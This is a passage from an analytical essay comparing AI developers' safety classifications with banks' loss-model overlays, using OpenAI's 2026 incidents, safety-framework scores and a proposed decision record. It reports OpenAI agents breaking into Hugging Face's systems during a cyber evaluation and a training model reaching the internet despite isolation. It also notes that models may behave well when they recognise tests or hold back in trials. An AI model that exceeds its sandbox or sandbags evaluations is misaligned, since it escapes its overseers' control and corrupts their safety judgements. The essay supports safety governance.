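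Limiting access first was sensible, because the failures occurred while OpenAI could still watch the model closely and stop it. The replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to the same kind of incidents. It resembles a bank testing a loss model on the years it used to fit it. The account also gives no counts, so "considerably more" could mean six actions out of ten or 98 out of 100.

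OpenAI's new safeguards against one kind of failure did not prevent others. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest and had not covered every model run that used tools. After the incident, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended the monitoring. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access despite the isolation. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

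Developers are generally weak at anticipating new kinds of failure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

### Where the comparison with banking holds

Banks and AI developers both lack data on the events they most need to forecast, and both have a stake in what they forecast. Banks' overlays tend to rise with their profits. An AI developer that finds its model dangerous may have to delay a product while its competitors release theirs. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that this competition leads companies to put quick deployment ahead of careful evaluation.

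Rules against self-serving judgements are much weaker in AI. Stelling and colleagues scored the written commitments of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median company scored 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. These scores don't measure what companies do in practice, and the criteria come from much older industries. But a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the problem does not fully explain the low scores.

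OpenAI has since added procedures. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's judgements "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of the board. Stelling and colleagues criticise discretionary language like "may", which here leaves outsiders unable to tell which judgements will be reviewed.

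### Where it fails

A bank that lends to 200 hauliers sees several defaults a year and can use them to correct its estimated probability of default. An AI developer hopes never to see a catastrophe, so it has almost no data for correcting its estimate. Suppose it puts the chance of a severe incident at 2% per release. If that estimate is right, the probability of ten releases without a severe incident is 82%. If the true chance is 10% per release, the probability is still 35%. Ten releases without a severe incident therefore reduce the odds of the 10% rate relative to the 2% rate by a factor of only 2.3. Developers can learn faster from minor incidents, as OpenAI did, if minor and severe incidents have similar causes.

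Developers also replace their models before they can learn much about them, whereas a bank can follow a three-year loan to its end. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and Astra in September, with several models in between. A judgement that applies only to a named model would be obsolete within months. Developers would do better to base each judgement on a combination of ability, tools and access, and to review it whenever one of these changes.

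Testing can also change a model's behaviour. A borrower can make its accounts look better for the bank, but it can't hide a missed payment for long. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may leave no comparable evidence of a problem.

The most important difference concerns safety margins. An expected credit loss must be unbiased, and the bank's margin belongs in its capital. But a safety classification combines an estimate with a decision. Suppose restricting a model costs 1m, while releasing a dangerous one without restrictions would cost 20m on average. If the restrictions prevent that harm, the developer should apply them whenever the model has more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. OpenAI could therefore have been right to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High even if the model was probably below that level. In this respect, the precaution is more like a bank's capital than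 an overlay.

A margin also has drawbacks, some of which can reduce safety. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. Restrictions can also slow people who repair software. According to CNA, OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the kernel of Linux, a widely used operating system. Keeping the model from defenders could cause harm if attackers find such flaws first.

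### Whether precautions become permanent

A developer can easily say that it cannot rule out a danger, but it will find that statement hard to withdraw. OpenAI applied High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because the model had passed all of the company's tests, and successors are rarely less capable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) records that a month later the company applied High safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time. Critics can fairly object that such a precaution will spread from model to model without anyone establishing the danger. They can also call it arbitrary, because the company decides when to impose and lift it. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, but an outsider cannot tell from that reason what evidence would end the delay.

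But a precaution may last because the danger has become real. OpenAI now has far better evidence than it had in February that its leading models are at least High. It has also relaxed some restrictions. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements, and in November it opened an earlier cyber model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to all customers approved for its advanced security programme.

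These examples show that a company can lift a precaution, but not that it will do so for good reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their safety commitments without a clear justification, so precautions may also end too early. The best way to keep precautions from ending too early or lasting too long is to set the conditions for lifting them when they begin. A bank should put the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep an expired overlay. If the harm would be severe and irreversible, a developer should keep the safeguards until it has completed the review, and set a deadline for the review so that the temporary restriction doesn't become permanent through neglect.

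### What to record

A developer could record a judgement about an imaginary model as follows.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can carry out a complete attack on a well-defended network |
| Estimate from tests alone | 15% |
| Estimate after judgement | 30% |
| Reason for the change | The tests had no active defenders, and two experts saw the model adapt to obstacles |
| Level that justifies restrictions | 5%, because a wrong release would cost 20 times as much as a restriction |
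| Scope | This model with network tools, for all customers |
| Evidence that would change the estimate | An outside team's trial against ten defended networks |
| Review | After three months, or sooner if the model, tools or access change |
| Who decides | A named executive, after an outside evaluator has given a separate estimate |

This record separates the estimate of 30% from the margin, which is the decision to restrict the model at any probability above 5%. Readers can therefore dispute the estimate if they think the experts exaggerate, or the margin if they think restrictions are too burdensome.

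It also makes the release condition concrete. Suppose a model with the ability would break into at least one of the ten networks in 90% of such trials, and a model without it in 5%. If the outside team sees no successful attack, the estimate falls from 30% to about 4%, and the developer can lift the restriction. If an attack succeeds, the estimate rises to about 89%. These figures hold only if the model tries its best, so the team would also have to look for signs that it was holding back.

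With many such records, outsiders could check whether claims that a developer rated at 30% proved true about 30% of the time. They would need agreement in advance on what counts as proof. This is difficult because researchers often rely on knowing unsafe behaviour when they see it, as Vadlamani and colleagues point out. The outside evaluator should write down its estimate before seeing the developer's, and should have the right to publish it without the developer's approval.
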